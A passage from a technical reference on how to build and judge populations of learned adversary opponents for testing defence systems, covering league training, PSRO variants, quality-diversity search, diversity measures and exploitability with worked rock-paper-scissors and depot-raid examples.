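A main exploiter trains only against main agents. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the software saves a frozen copy to the league and resets the exploiter to its starting policy, so it has to find a weakness from the beginning again. League exploiters train against everyone in the league to find strategies that no member can beat. The software saves copies of them under a similar 70% rule but resets them only a quarter of the time.

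Vinyals and colleagues say that exploiters may find specialist strategies that are easy to beat. Their specialism can make them more useful to a tester than the champion, just as always-paper was the best test of the rock-heavy system. However, AlphaStar's main exploiters specialised in the flaws of its main agents. Another system may have different flaws, so a tester who reuses a league's old exploiters can't be sure that any of them will expose those flaws.

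#### Choosing whom to play

The league also varies how often an agent meets each opponent, based on the agent's win rate x against that opponent. The sampling rule gives the opponent a weight of (1 − x)^p, then divides it by the sum of all the weights to get the probability of a match. A larger p concentrates practice on the hardest opponents. An opponent that the agent always beats gets a weight of zero. Struggling main agents and the main exploiters use x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about equal strength.

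With three invented opponents, the rules divide an agent's games like this:

| Agent's win rate | Equal sampling | (1 − x), p = 1 | (1 − x)², p = 2 | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 8% | 1% | 18% |
| 60% | 33% | 31% | 20% | 49% |
| 20% | 33% | 62% | 79% | 33% |

With equal sampling, an agent can raise its average result by beating many easy opponents while neglecting one rare, dangerous counter-strategy. Weighted sampling makes this harder. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) contrasts league training, in which the main agent has to beat every opponent in the population, with PSRO, in which a policy trains against a subset chosen using game theory.

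The weights only redistribute practice among opponents that already exist. New tactics have to come from the learning agents, and Vinyals and colleagues give an example of why this is harder than the case for variety might suggest. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units does worse if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct steps needed to use them well. The policy therefore tends to keep using ground units even if aircraft would be better.

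Their solution was to train every agent to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games, and then penalise it for straying too far from human play. The main agents were also rewarded for following strategies sampled from the recordings, so much of the league's variety came from people. Defence testers have far fewer recordings of enemy commanders, and that shortage was one reason to generate opponents.

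#### Size and cost

The league had 12 learning agents: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the game's three playable races. Each agent used 32 of Google's third-generation AI chips for 44 days, or about 46 chip-years across all 12. Training produced almost 900 frozen players.

Smaller leagues may have weaker exploiters. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild the league with fewer resources, and reports that a single training period for the exploiters would have taken more than ten days at the original length. With shorter periods, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, and the problem grew as training went on. A military league could have the same problem if its simulator is slow.

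#### Population-based training

The name "population-based training" causes some confusion because, in its narrow sense, it refers to a way of tuning hyperparameters, the settings such as learning speed that a developer would otherwise pick by hand. Many copies of an agent train in parallel, and the software periodically replaces the worst copies with the best ones and slightly alters their settings. This method discards the weakest copies because it aims to produce one strong agent, whereas a league keeps them because a player that loses to most of the league may still beat the main agent.

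Population-based training can be combined with a varied set of opponents. *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (Irpan, 2019) describes the first public version of AlphaStar as using population-based training, with each agent given a slightly different reward and some rewarded for exploiting particular rivals. But a claim that developers used "population-based training" does not establish that they have a varied set of opponents to test against.

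### Newer ways to find the next opponent

PSRO's payoff table records only matches within the population. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved that for any rule that chooses the mixture from this table alone, and for any number of strategies, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy. In some of these games, a rule that used the full game would need to add only a few.

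Global PSRO tries out several candidates before it adds one to the population. It draws several different mixtures from the population and trains a response to each. It then estimates what the population exploitability would be after adding each response, and keeps the one that gives the lowest estimate. The estimate requires training an opponent against the enlarged population, and the method adds that opponent too. To save computation, one neural network represents all the candidates, with the mixture as an extra input.

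Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, giving each the same amount of simulated play. Population exploitability was 0.046 for Global PSRO and 0.193 for PSRO with the ordinary equilibrium rule. Yao and colleagues' method, which rewards new policies for being different, reached 0.149 in its best version. All three figures are estimates averaged over four runs. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, the ordinary equilibrium rule was about as good or slightly better.

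The Goofspiel result counts against the assumption that dissimilar opponents automatically make a good population. But it does not show that Global PSRO would make a better test set, because a population with low exploitability can still leave a large discovery gap.

#### Opponents written as code

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training of a response with a language model that writes a program to beat the current opponents. The prompt contains the rules of the game, the programming interface and either the opponents' source code or a summary of how they play. The software runs the program, reports its score and can prompt the model for revisions before adding the program to the population. One version uses AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system that generates many variants of a program and selects among them.

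The researchers ran the method with Gemini 2.5 Pro for 20 iterations on 1,000-round rock-paper-scissors matches. They then played the result against 43 bots that people had written for competitions. The table gives points per match.

| Method | Average score | Loss to the most damaging bot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Language model with simple revision, shown opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
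| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |

Both language-model versions did far better than the PSRO baseline. Of the two, the version with the smaller worst loss also won much less from weak bots. Hennes and colleagues explain that the search concentrates on strong opponents because weak ones drop out of the equilibrium. AlphaEvolve's worst loss varied a lot between runs, with a spread of about 20 points.

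Readable opponents would help with the validation problem that learned enemies create. An intelligence analyst can't tell from a neural network whether a real commander might fight that way, but could read a commented program that sends two drones north as a decoy. The language model also draws on ideas from its training text, so it doesn't have to discover air power by chance, though that text may bias it towards tactics that people have already written about. Both games in the study, rock-paper-scissors and a small form of poker, are much simpler than a combat simulator.

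#### Keeping an archive of unlike opponents

Quality-diversity search makes variety part of the goal. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviour into cells and keeps the best solution found so far in each one. For raids on the drone-defended depot, a developer might define 12 cells by the number of directions of attack (one to four) and the gap between the first and last arrivals (short, medium or long).

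The algorithm takes a stored raid, alters it at random and simulates the result. If the new raid falls in an empty cell, the archive keeps it even if it does little damage. If the cell already has a raid, the archive keeps the more damaging of the two. A clumsy attack from two directions with a long gap would therefore survive, because it competes only with other raids in its cell. Further changes might turn it into the decoy attack. A method that kept only the most damaging raid overall could have deleted the clumsy version early.

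The choice of cells strongly affects which raids are kept. If the developer had described raids by size and altitude, the decoy would have shared a cell with ordinary massed attacks and might have lost its place to one of them.

An opponent adds a complication, because the same attacker behaves differently against different defenders. Anne and colleagues work on Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches each side in turn. In a game of cat and mouse, it fixes a set of cats and builds an archive of mice against each one. It then fixes some of those mice as opponents and searches for cats.

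Their paper improves how the algorithm selects opponents. The original rule picked mice that behaved differently from one another. One of the new rules plays all the stored mice against the previous cats in a tournament, then ranks the cats separately for each mouse by how well that mouse did against them. It groups mice with similar rankings and picks the best from each group, so the next cats face different kinds of difficulty. Across Pong, cat-and-mouse and a team pursuit game, selecting by tournament results gave better and more varied solutions than the original rule.

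Anne and colleagues distinguish self-play, which aims to find the most robust player, from their own search, which aims to find the many ways to beat a given opponent. Of the methods described here, quality-diversity search comes closest to what supporters of the second view want. But an archive built against one defender describes attacks on that defender, and testers would have to rerun the attacks, and perhaps the search, against a different defender.

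### From games to drones and aircraft

Researchers have applied these methods to drones and air combat. The net-carrying interceptor drones and the hierarchical air-combat agents mentioned earlier both train against saved policies, as in fictitious play. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of PSRO, cites a game-theoretic study of groups of drones fighting beyond visual range.

Geles and colleagues trained drone-racing policies with a form of league training and flew them on real drones. Their opponent pool combines old versions of the learning policy with policies that trained alone and ignore other drones, and policies that trained together in a group. In over 64,000 simulated four-drone races, league training produced the highest completion rate, and its average lap of 4.96 seconds was only 0.03 seconds slower than that of the solo policies. Policies trained by fictitious self-play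 completed about 80% of the race distance at 5.06 seconds a lap.

The comparison favours the league somewhat. Geles and colleagues took the racers for this evaluation from the training methods they were comparing, so the league policy had practised against two of the types it met. It also flew five one-on-one races with real drones against a more independent opponent, a five-time Swiss national champion. The league policy finished all five, and the champion averaged 53% of the distance. But a racing pilot is trying to finish first, and someone trying to bring the other drone down might have found weaknesses that the races didn't reveal.

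### An air-combat pool that starts from one expert

Military developers without a large archive of human play need another starting point. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, started from a single rule-based expert their laboratory had written. Their simulator pits two aircraft against two at long range, each carrying four missiles.

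New opponents for the pool come from the agent's own training. Every 20 episodes, the software makes five altered copies of the learning policy and tries them against an opponent from the pool. If the best copy beats the current policy by a set margin, the software moves the policy part of the way towards that copy. The updated policy then fights the rule-based expert. If the policy wins more than half the time, the software adds a copy of it to the pool.

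The expert is also used to measure each opponent's difficulty, defined as the opponent's win rate against the expert. Training begins with easier opponents and moves gradually to harder ones, up to a target difficulty of 80%. Once the pool holds more than 50 policies, the software removes policies, starting with those whose difficulty is furthest from the current policy's level.

This ensures that every learned member has shown basic competence against a known standard, so the agent does not spend its time on aircraft that fly into the boundary. It also allows a policy to enter by fighting in a way the expert's programmers never considered, provided that it wins.

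But an opponent that usually loses to the expert can never enter the population, however dangerous it is to the system under test. Suppose the expert always plays rock. Of the three single-move policies, only paper beats it, so paper can join and scissors cannot. A system under test that always plays paper beats the expert and draws with the paper player, so it appears safe, but it would lose every round to scissors, which the entry rule excludes.

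The pool is also narrow because all its learned members are earlier stages of one policy, trained with one set of rewards. Tactics that this policy never used will be missing, just as a StarCraft league that had only ever used ground units might lack air power. The random alterations encourage exploration, but each one starts from the current policy.

A single difficulty score cannot measure how much the members of a population differ. One opponent may beat the expert in 70% of fights by firing early, and another may win as often by evading until the expert runs out of missiles. Both have a difficulty of 0.7, so the sampling rule treats them as equivalent. The removal rule also ignores such differences, and would discard an unusual opponent with a low score before a near-duplicate with a score the rule favours.

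The simulator sets further limits that more training would not remove. A learned policy chooses among ten commands, such as climbing, turning and launching a missile, and none of them lets it jam a radar or release a decoy. It observes only its own aircraft, the nearest enemy and the nearest incoming missile. It has no direct information about its wingman or the second enemy, which makes it hard to learn a trap that depends on where all four aircraft are.

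Li and colleagues built the pool to train an agent, and it may work well for that. Their agent's win rate in training settled at about 90%, and the agent did well in 1,000-fight match-ups with agents from other algorithms. But those rivals had trained against the same generated opponents, so the match-ups are a weak test of how the agent handles unfamiliar tactics. A tester who inherited the pool would have up to 50 opponents but could not tell from their number or difficulty scores how many different ways of fighting they represent.

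## How the variety of a population is measured

The number of opponents in a population is the simplest figure to report, but it is a poor measure of the population's variety. If a hundred raids are all copies of one attack from the north, a system that stops one will stop the rest, and the test covers a single tactic. Learned populations also contain near-copies. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, applied their method to a table of results for 888 policies from AlphaStar's training. It got closer to equilibrium play than rival methods and needed fewer than 50 of the policies.

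Some measures of a population's variety compare the policies' results, and others compare their actions. The results-based measures start from the payoff table that PSRO also uses, in which each policy's row lists its average score against each opponent.

### Effective diversity

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to ignore differences that have no effect on results, and also agents that merely find new ways to lose. They first find an equilibrium of the payoff table, which gives each policy a weight. Then they look at every pair in which one policy beats the other, multiply the winning margin by both policies' weights, and add up the products:

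```
effective diversity = sum over all pairs (i, j) of  p_i × p_j × max(0, m_ij)

p_i  = weight of policy i in the equilibrium
m_ij = average score of policy i against policy j
```

In rock-paper-scissors, each move has a weight of 1/3. There are three winning pairs, each worth 1/3 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/9, so the effective diversity is 1/3. If the population has only rock and scissors, the equilibrium is to play rock every time. Scissors then has no weight and rock draws with itself, so the effective diversity is 0.

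Adding a second copy of rock to rock, paper and scissors leaves the effective diversity at 1/3. The two rocks share the original rock's weight of 1/3, so paper's win over rock becomes two smaller wins with the same total. A simple count of moves would rise from three to four, even though the copy adds no variety.

A diversity score weighted by the equilibrium is less suitable for choosing test opponents, because a policy with no weight in the equilibrium adds nothing to the score. Scissors, for example, is useless to a player who already has rock, but it is the most damaging opponent for a system that favours paper. Perez Nieves and colleagues make the related criticism that weak agents may be good at niche tasks or lead to stronger policies later in training.

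They also describe a game in which effective diversity fails badly as a measure. The game is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that beats each of the other three by 0.4. The equilibrium is then to play the fourth move every time, so effective diversity falls from 1/3 to 0, even though the population has gained an opponent and lost none.

The score can also depend on which equilibrium the software finds. Suppose the fourth policy instead mixes rock, paper and scissors evenly. It draws with every policy on average, so always playing it is an equilibrium. Mixing the three single moves evenly is also an equilibrium, as is any combination of these two strategies. The same four policies can therefore score anything from 0 to 1/3. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium that spreads the weight most evenly, which gives 3/16, or about 0.19.

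*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) compares six solvers on small games, one of which contains a duplicated action. In that game, CFR+ and fictitious play both came within about 0.01 of exact equilibrium play, but they settled at 0.25 and 0.50 on the paper's scale for where a solution lies among the equilibria. Two testers with identical opponents could therefore report different effective diversities if they used different solvers.

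### Expected cardinality

Perez Nieves and colleagues measure diversity without relying on equilibria. They use a determinantal point process, which draws a random subset of the population's policies so that similar policies rarely appear together. Their measure is the expected cardinality, which is the average number of policies in the subset.

If each member's payoff row is treated as an arrow in space, the probability of drawing a subset is proportional to the squared length, area or volume that its arrows span. Two identical arrows span no area, so the process never draws two members with identical payoff rows together. Two arrows at right angles span the largest area their lengths allow.

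For rock, paper and scissors, the rows are (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0). Each has a squared length of 2, and each pair spans a squared area of 3. The three together span no volume, because each is minus the sum of the other two, so they lie in a plane. The empty subset has a weight of 1 by convention. The same calculation for a population with a second copy of rock gives the right-hand column.

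| Size of subset | Total weight: rock, paper, scissors | Total weight: rock, rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 25 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 0 |
| Average size | (6 + 18) / 16 = 1.5 | (10 + 50) / 36 ≈ 1.67 |

Listing every subset is impossible for a large population, but a formula gives the same answer directly. If M is the payoff table and I is the identity matrix:

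```
L = M × (M transposed)
expected cardinality = trace of  I − (L + I)^(−1)
```

The volume spanned by the whole population would be a simpler measure, but a single duplicate policy reduces it to zero, however varied the others are. *A Unified Algorithm Framework for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2022), which uses the same mathematics to train robots, gives this as its reason for preferring the expected cardinality.

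Adding copies of a strategy still raises expected cardinality somewhat. The second rock adds a column to the payoff table as well as a row, which makes the rows for paper and scissors longer. With a hundred copies of rock plus paper and scissors, the score reaches 1.99. The score is always below the rank of the table, which is the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others. The rank here is 2, and adding copies does not change it, so the score never reaches 2.

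The score also depends on the units of the payoffs. If a win counts as 10 points instead of 1, the original three moves also score 1.99. Perez Nieves and colleagues consider a version that avoids this problem by giving every row length one. Without a convention like this, a tester cannot compare scores from two simulators that award points differently.

Their argument for expected cardinality is that different policies are not always diverse. One player might choose rock 99% of the time and scissors 1%, and another rock 98% and scissors 2%. The rank would count them as two strategies. If both are scored against opponents that always play rock, always play paper or always play scissors, adding the second player to the first raises the expected cardinality by about 0.13, the same as adding an exact copy. Adding always-scissors to always-rock raises it by 0.58.

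Expected cardinality and effective diversity can also move in opposite directions. Adding a fourth move that beats the other three to rock, paper and scissors raises the expected cardinality from 1.5 to 2.15 but lowers the effective diversity to 0, so any claim that one population is "more diverse" than another needs to specify the measure.

The table below compares both measures with the discovery gap for the rock-heavy system in the earlier example.

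| Opponents | Number | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality | Discovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of rock | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Rock, scissors | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 3 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 copies of rock, paper, scissors | 102 | 0.33 | 1.99 | 0 |

If the system under test does worst against paper in rock-paper-scissors, a population of paper alone reveals that result even though it has no diversity. A population of rock and scissors has a higher expected cardinality but misses it. Neither diversity formula includes the system under test, so neither score can show whether a population contains the opponent that system does worst against.

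### Actions and results

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* sorts existing measures into two kinds. Behavioural diversity is how differently policies act, and response diversity is how differently they score against a common set of opponents. Perez Nieves and colleagues use the term "behavioural diversity" in their title, but they calculate it from payoffs, so it counts as response diversity under this scheme.

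The paper measures behaviour with the occupancy measure, which records how often each combination of situation and action occurs when a policy plays. For a raid on the drone-defended depot, a situation might be the positions of all the drones and an action might be a turn to the south. The paper compares a new policy's record with that of the population's current equilibrium mixture, using a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

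```
behavioural diversity of a new policy
  = divergence between  (situations and actions of the new policy)
                   and  (situations and actions of the current mixture)
    with both playing against the same opponents
```

In a game with a single move, the difference between two opponents is the difference between the probabilities they assign to each option. One common divergence adds up the absolute differences in probability and halves the total. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock differs from an even mixture of the three moves by (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 2 = 2/3.

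That example also shows a weakness of the measure. If the population already contains rock, paper and scissors, a second copy of rock still scores 2/3, because the measure compares it with the population's average and not with its members. Yao and colleagues point out this limitation and add that in practice researchers use the measure alongside response diversity.

The paper measures response diversity as the squared distance between the new policy's row of scores and the closest row that any mixture of the existing policies could produce. Suppose the population consists of rock and scissors, and so do the common opponents. Rock's row is (0, 1) and scissors' row is (−1, 0). If the new policy plays paper, its row is (1, −1), and the closest mixture is half rock and half scissors, at (−0.5, 0.5). The squared distance is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. A second rock would score 0, and so would any mixture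 of rock and scissors.

Two raids on the depot can differ in behaviour but not in response. They might take different valleys, arrive at the same time and do the same damage against every defender tested. Raids that behave almost identically can also have very different results. For example, two raids might follow the same route, except that one pauses for a minute, just long enough for the interceptors to run out of battery. Balduzzi and colleagues would ignore the choice of valley, but a tester might not want to, because the next defender may have a blind spot in one of the valleys.

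In large games, both kinds of measure are approximate or require a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate the exact divergence in a complex simulator, so the paper trains a neural network on situations and actions that the population has already produced, and treats a large prediction error as a sign of novelty. Response diversity needs a full payoff table. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which testers run 1,000 games for each entry. At that rate, playing 50 opponents against one another takes 1,225 pairings and more than 1.2 million games before testing of the system itself begins.

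### Filling a grid of behaviours

Quality-diversity researchers often report coverage, the share of cells in a grid that their archive has filled. In the earlier example, the developer sorted raids into 12 cells by the number of attack directions and the gap between the first and last arrivals. An archive with raids in nine of those cells has a coverage of 75%. This measure most resembles the coverage figures that testers already use, because both are fractions of a total.

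However, the developer chose that denominator, and a different choice would change the coverage of the same raids. Splitting each of the three arrival-gap bands in two gives 24 cells, of which the nine raids cover at most 38%. Adding three altitude bands to the original grid gives 36 cells and reduces coverage to 25%. The grid also doesn't measure variety in anything the developer left out, so an archive could fill every cell without including a raid that uses jamming.

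The defender also affects which cell a raid falls in. If the defender sometimes chases decoys and sometimes ignores them, one simple attacker may land in several cells and make the grid look well filled. Anne and colleagues accept using grid coverage to compare two runs on the same problem, but not to establish whether both sides have many different solutions.

Anne and colleagues' own algorithm uses a set number of movable cells instead of a fixed grid. When the archive is full, the algorithm finds the two cells whose centres are closest together. A new behaviour replaces one of them if it is further from every cell's centre than those two centres are from each other. The developer does not have to draw boundaries in advance, but once the archive is full, it stays full however much behaviour remains undiscovered. To compare archives, Anne and colleagues propose six measures based on a tournament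 between the sets of solutions found by different versions of the algorithm, so the scores depend on which versions take part.

### Why a wider spread of payoffs may not help

Population exploitability, the exploitability of the best mixture that the population can form, answers a different question. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where both sides have the same options and perfect play ends level, the definition is:

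```
population exploitability
  = the minimum, over all mixtures of the population,
    of the highest score any policy in the strategy space gets against that mixture
```

In the population of rock and scissors, q is the share of rock in the mixture. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it gains q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average. Rock gains 1 − q, and scissors never gains. Raising q increases paper's gain and reduces rock's, so the best mixture makes the two equal, at q = 2/3. The enemy then gains 1/3 per round, as in the first table of this reference.

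When the two sides have different options, Yao and colleagues average population exploitability over both. They designed this measure to replace the more common practice of judging a population by the exploitability of its current equilibrium mixture. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity* gives an example of how the common practice can mislead. In a game of rock-paper-scissors, one player has all three moves and the other has only rock. In the equilibrium of their payoff table, the first player always plays paper, which always loses to scissors. By the common practice, the first player's population looks as weak as the second's, although it contains everything needed for perfect play and has a population exploitability of 0.

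Yao and colleagues then use this quantity to criticise most earlier diversity measures. Those measures encourage a population to enlarge its gamescape, which is the set of all payoff rows that mixtures of its policies can produce. Yao and colleagues prove that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability.

Their counterexample gives one player three extra moves: strong rock, strong paper and strong scissors. Each strong move beats its ordinary version and otherwise scores the same as it. The player's population consists of the first three policies in the table below, and the known opponents play rock, paper, or an even mixture of the two. The player can add one of two candidates. The last column shows scores against scissors, which is not among the known opponents.

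| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against half rock, half paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong rock | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Strong paper | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Candidate: strong scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half strong rock | +0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | +1 |

Strong scissors gets the same results as ordinary scissors against the known opponents, so it adds nothing to the gamescape. The other candidate has a new combination of scores and enlarges the gamescape, so a developer who wanted a larger one would choose that candidate.

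It is the wrong choice, because with strong scissors the player can mix the three strong moves equally and win an average of 1/3 a round against any opponent. With the other candidate, the most the player can guarantee is 1/5. That candidate never scores better than strong rock, which the population already had, and its results are new only because some of them are worse. Yao and colleagues warn that rewarding a larger gamescape can teach a policy to lose on purpose to get unusual scores.

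They instead propose enlarging the policy hull, the set of all policies that can be made by mixing members of the population. If one hull contains another, the larger one cannot have a higher population exploitability, because every mixture in the smaller hull is still available and so the best mixture cannot get worse. Their measure is therefore the distance from a new policy to the nearest mixture in the hull, based on action probabilities. In the example, strong scissors is outside the hull, even though its known results are identical to those of scissors.

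Their practical version again depends partly on known opponents, because it averages the differences in action over situations that arise in play. In their experiments, those situations come from games against the current equilibrium mixture of opponents. The measure therefore scores two policies as identical if they differ only in situations those opponents never create.

For a tester, "cannot make it worse" is also a weak guarantee. The discovery gap has the same property, since adding an opponent can only lower the system's worst result or leave it unchanged, and this holds even if the opponent is useless. As the even mixture in rock-paper-scissors showed, a population with an exploitability of zero may expose no flaws. Yao and colleagues have a strong argument against using the gamescape to find an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that their replacement measures how well a population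 tests a particular system.

### The missing denominator

Testers can state the full range of altitudes or raid sizes and calculate how much of it they have sampled. None of the diversity measures lets them do this for the strategy space. Descriptor grids depend on which features someone chose to record, and payoff-based measures depend on the opponents already found. Behavioural measures also depend on those opponents if they observe policies only in play against them.

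A population that contains every move in rock-paper-scissors has an expected cardinality of 1.5. The same three policies also score 1.5 in a game with a fourth move that beats them all. The payoff table for the three policies is identical in both games, so it cannot be used to tell whether a population is complete or lacks the most dangerous policy.

Population exploitability refers to the whole strategy space, so it avoids this problem in principle. But calculating it requires a best response from that space, which testers lack. The estimates that Zhang and colleagues use will be too low if the opponent they train is weak. In a football simulator, *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity* reports goal differences against built-in teams instead of exploitability or population exploitability, because approximate best responses there can be quite inaccurate. Wang and colleagues add that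 even when a population contains every policy needed for equilibrium play, the strategy it finally produces still requires a best-response calculation.

### The case for measuring variety anyway

Supporters of diversity can accept these points and still object to the comparison with always-paper. That opponent exposes the rock-heavy system but not one that favours paper. Testing against a population of rock, paper and scissors finds the worst result of any system that plays the game, so testers who do not know what flaws the next version will have are right to prefer it.

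The number of distinct ways to win may be smaller than it looks. Balduzzi and colleagues report that many games have a simple underlying structure. They plotted the results of four populations of 40 agents, each population from a different basic type of game, and needed only one or two dimensions out of a possible 40. If combat simulators are similar, a few dozen well-chosen opponents might represent most of the ways to win.

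The number of dimensions is also calculated from the opponents already found. The payoff table for rock, paper and scissors has a rank of 2, but adding a fourth move can raise it to 4. A tester who had seen only the first three moves would then conclude that the game was simpler than it is.

Adding opponents until the diversity score stops rising is more practical, but the score also levels off when a search method stops finding new strategies, even if more exist. In the four-move game, the method that Balduzzi and colleagues designed to promote effective diversity can start from rock, paper or scissors and stop without trying the fourth move. Perez Nieves and colleagues report a similar result in the AlphaStar table, where several competing methods stopped finding new strategies while theirs continued.

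A low score is more useful to testers than a high one. If a pool of 50 air-combat opponents has an expected cardinality of 1.2 on a sensible scale, its members get very similar results, and the testers should look for others before they run thousands of engagements. The exception is when the opponents used for comparison are too alike to reveal how the members differ, as with scissors and strong scissors. A score of 20 would show that the members differ in many ways, but not how many other ways of fighting are missing.

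## The case for searching for the opponent that does worst damage

A diversity score describes a set of opponents without taking the system under test into account. People who judge a test by its worst opponent freeze the system's policy and search for the opponent that does the system the most damage. They accept the test as adequate only if a determined search finds no opponent more damaging than those already in the test.

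The argument for searching for the most damaging opponent is that an enemy needs only one winning strategy. Suppose a system stops every attack of nine kinds and no attack of a tenth. On average it stops 90% of attacks across the ten kinds, which would be a fair forecast if the enemy picked at random. But an enemy who has found the tenth kind will use it every time, and the system will stop nothing.

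Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that predicting how often each opponent will appear may be impractical or impossible, and that a distribution of opponents may not even exist. The standard alternative is to prepare for the worst-case opponent, which does not require such a prediction.

Computer-poker researchers adopted this standard early because most of their programs try to approximate perfect play, which guarantees the best possible worst case. Researchers who study adversarial policies, which are trained to make one particular agent fail, have a similar concern. As Timbers and colleagues explain, an agent that learned by playing itself has seen only some of the ways to play. An opponent can lead it into unfamiliar situations with legal moves, either deliberately or by playing badly.

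### Exploitability and NashConv

Exploitability, introduced earlier with rock-paper-scissors, describes one policy. NashConv is a related measure for a whole set of players. It is the sum of what each player could gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs.

```
exploitability of player i's policy
  = v_i − (player i's score against a best response)

v_i = player i's score when both sides play perfectly

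gain of player i
  = (best score i could get against the others' current policies)
    − (score i gets now)

NashConv = sum of the gains of all players
```

In a simple example, a depot has six trucks on its north side and three on its south side. The defender can guard one side and the attacker can strike one side, and neither sees the other's choice. A strike destroys every truck on an unguarded side and none on a guarded one.

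In perfect play, the defender guards the north two-thirds of the time. A strike on the north then destroys 6 × 1/3 = 2 trucks on average, and a strike on the south destroys 3 × 2/3 = 2, so the attacker can't do better by preferring either side. The attacker strikes the north a third of the time, and the defender then loses 2 trucks on average whichever side it guards, so the value of the game is 2 trucks.

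Now suppose each side tosses its own coin to choose between north and south. The attacker destroys 2.25 trucks on average. An attacker who knew the defender was choosing this way would always strike the north and raise the average to 3. A defender who knew the attacker was choosing this way would always guard the north and reduce the average to 1.5.

| Quantity | Calculation | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
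| Defender's exploitability | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| Attacker's exploitability | 2 − 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Attacker's gain from changing | 3 − 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Defender's gain from changing | 2.25 − 1.5 | 0.75 |
| NashConv | 0.75 + 0.75 | 1.5 |

The two exploitabilities also add up to 1.5, because their sum always equals NashConv when one side's gain is the other's loss. Many papers, including those by Timbers and colleagues and by Rudolph and colleagues, divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability. Here that gives 0.75, which understates the defender's weakness because it averages that weakness with the attacker's smaller one. A tester with one frozen defence system needs the defender's own figure, which is 1.

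Poker researchers can avoid calculating the value of the game by having two players swap seats after every hand. Neither then has an advantage across the two hands, so their combined value is zero. A depot's defence system never plays as the attacker, so its testers must find the value another way or report the worst score itself, which here is a loss of 3 trucks.

### Finding the worst opponent exactly

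If a game is small enough, software can find the best response by working backwards through the game tree, which branches at every choice and chance event. The software multiplies the payoff at each end point by the probability that the system's policy and chance events lead there. The exploiter has to choose the same action in all situations it can't tell apart, so the software adds up each action's weighted payoffs across those situations and keeps the action with the highest total. In the depot game, the exploiter can't see which side the coin-tossing defender is guarding, so the software compares totals of 3 for the north and 1.5 for the south, and keeps the north.

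Linear programming, a standard method of optimising under constraints, can also find a best response, and it can find the value of the game as well. For the depot, the software chooses the probability p of guarding the north that makes t, the average loss, as small as possible:

```
minimise t
subject to   6 × (1 − p) ≤ t     (the attacker strikes the north)
             3 × p       ≤ t     (the attacker strikes the south)

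answer:  p = 2/3,  t = 2
```

Both methods become computationally demanding as the game grows. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, studied two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 9 × 10^17 game states. A computer examining three billion states a second would need ten years to go through them once.

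They reduced this to 76 days on one processor, or about a day on 72. Most of the reduction came from removing repeated work. A player may hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards, but the opponent can't see which, so the software can calculate the probabilities of the opponent's hands once and use them for every pair. The researchers estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster. Treating equivalent suits as one also made the game tree 21.5 times smaller.

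Exact calculation is now easy for somewhat smaller games. Rudolph and colleagues released software that calculates exact exploitability in five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have millions of information states (distinct situations as a player sees them), and each calculation takes less than two minutes on an ordinary computer.

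The researchers then used it to compare learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs. Elaborate methods based on fictitious play and double oracle, including PSRO, did not beat simpler methods that improve one policy by self-play with some added randomness. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that many researchers had believed the opposite partly because they judged algorithms by matches between them, which are hard to interpret when strategies beat one another in cycles.

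None of this applies directly to a combat simulator. Exact methods work only if software can list every situation in the game and the system's probability of taking each action in each one is known. Positions and speeds in a combat simulator are continuous, so its situations cannot all be listed.

### Local best response

No-limit poker, in which players can bet any number of chips, is also too large for an exact calculation. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) therefore introduced local best response, an exploiter that needs little computation and looks only one action ahead.

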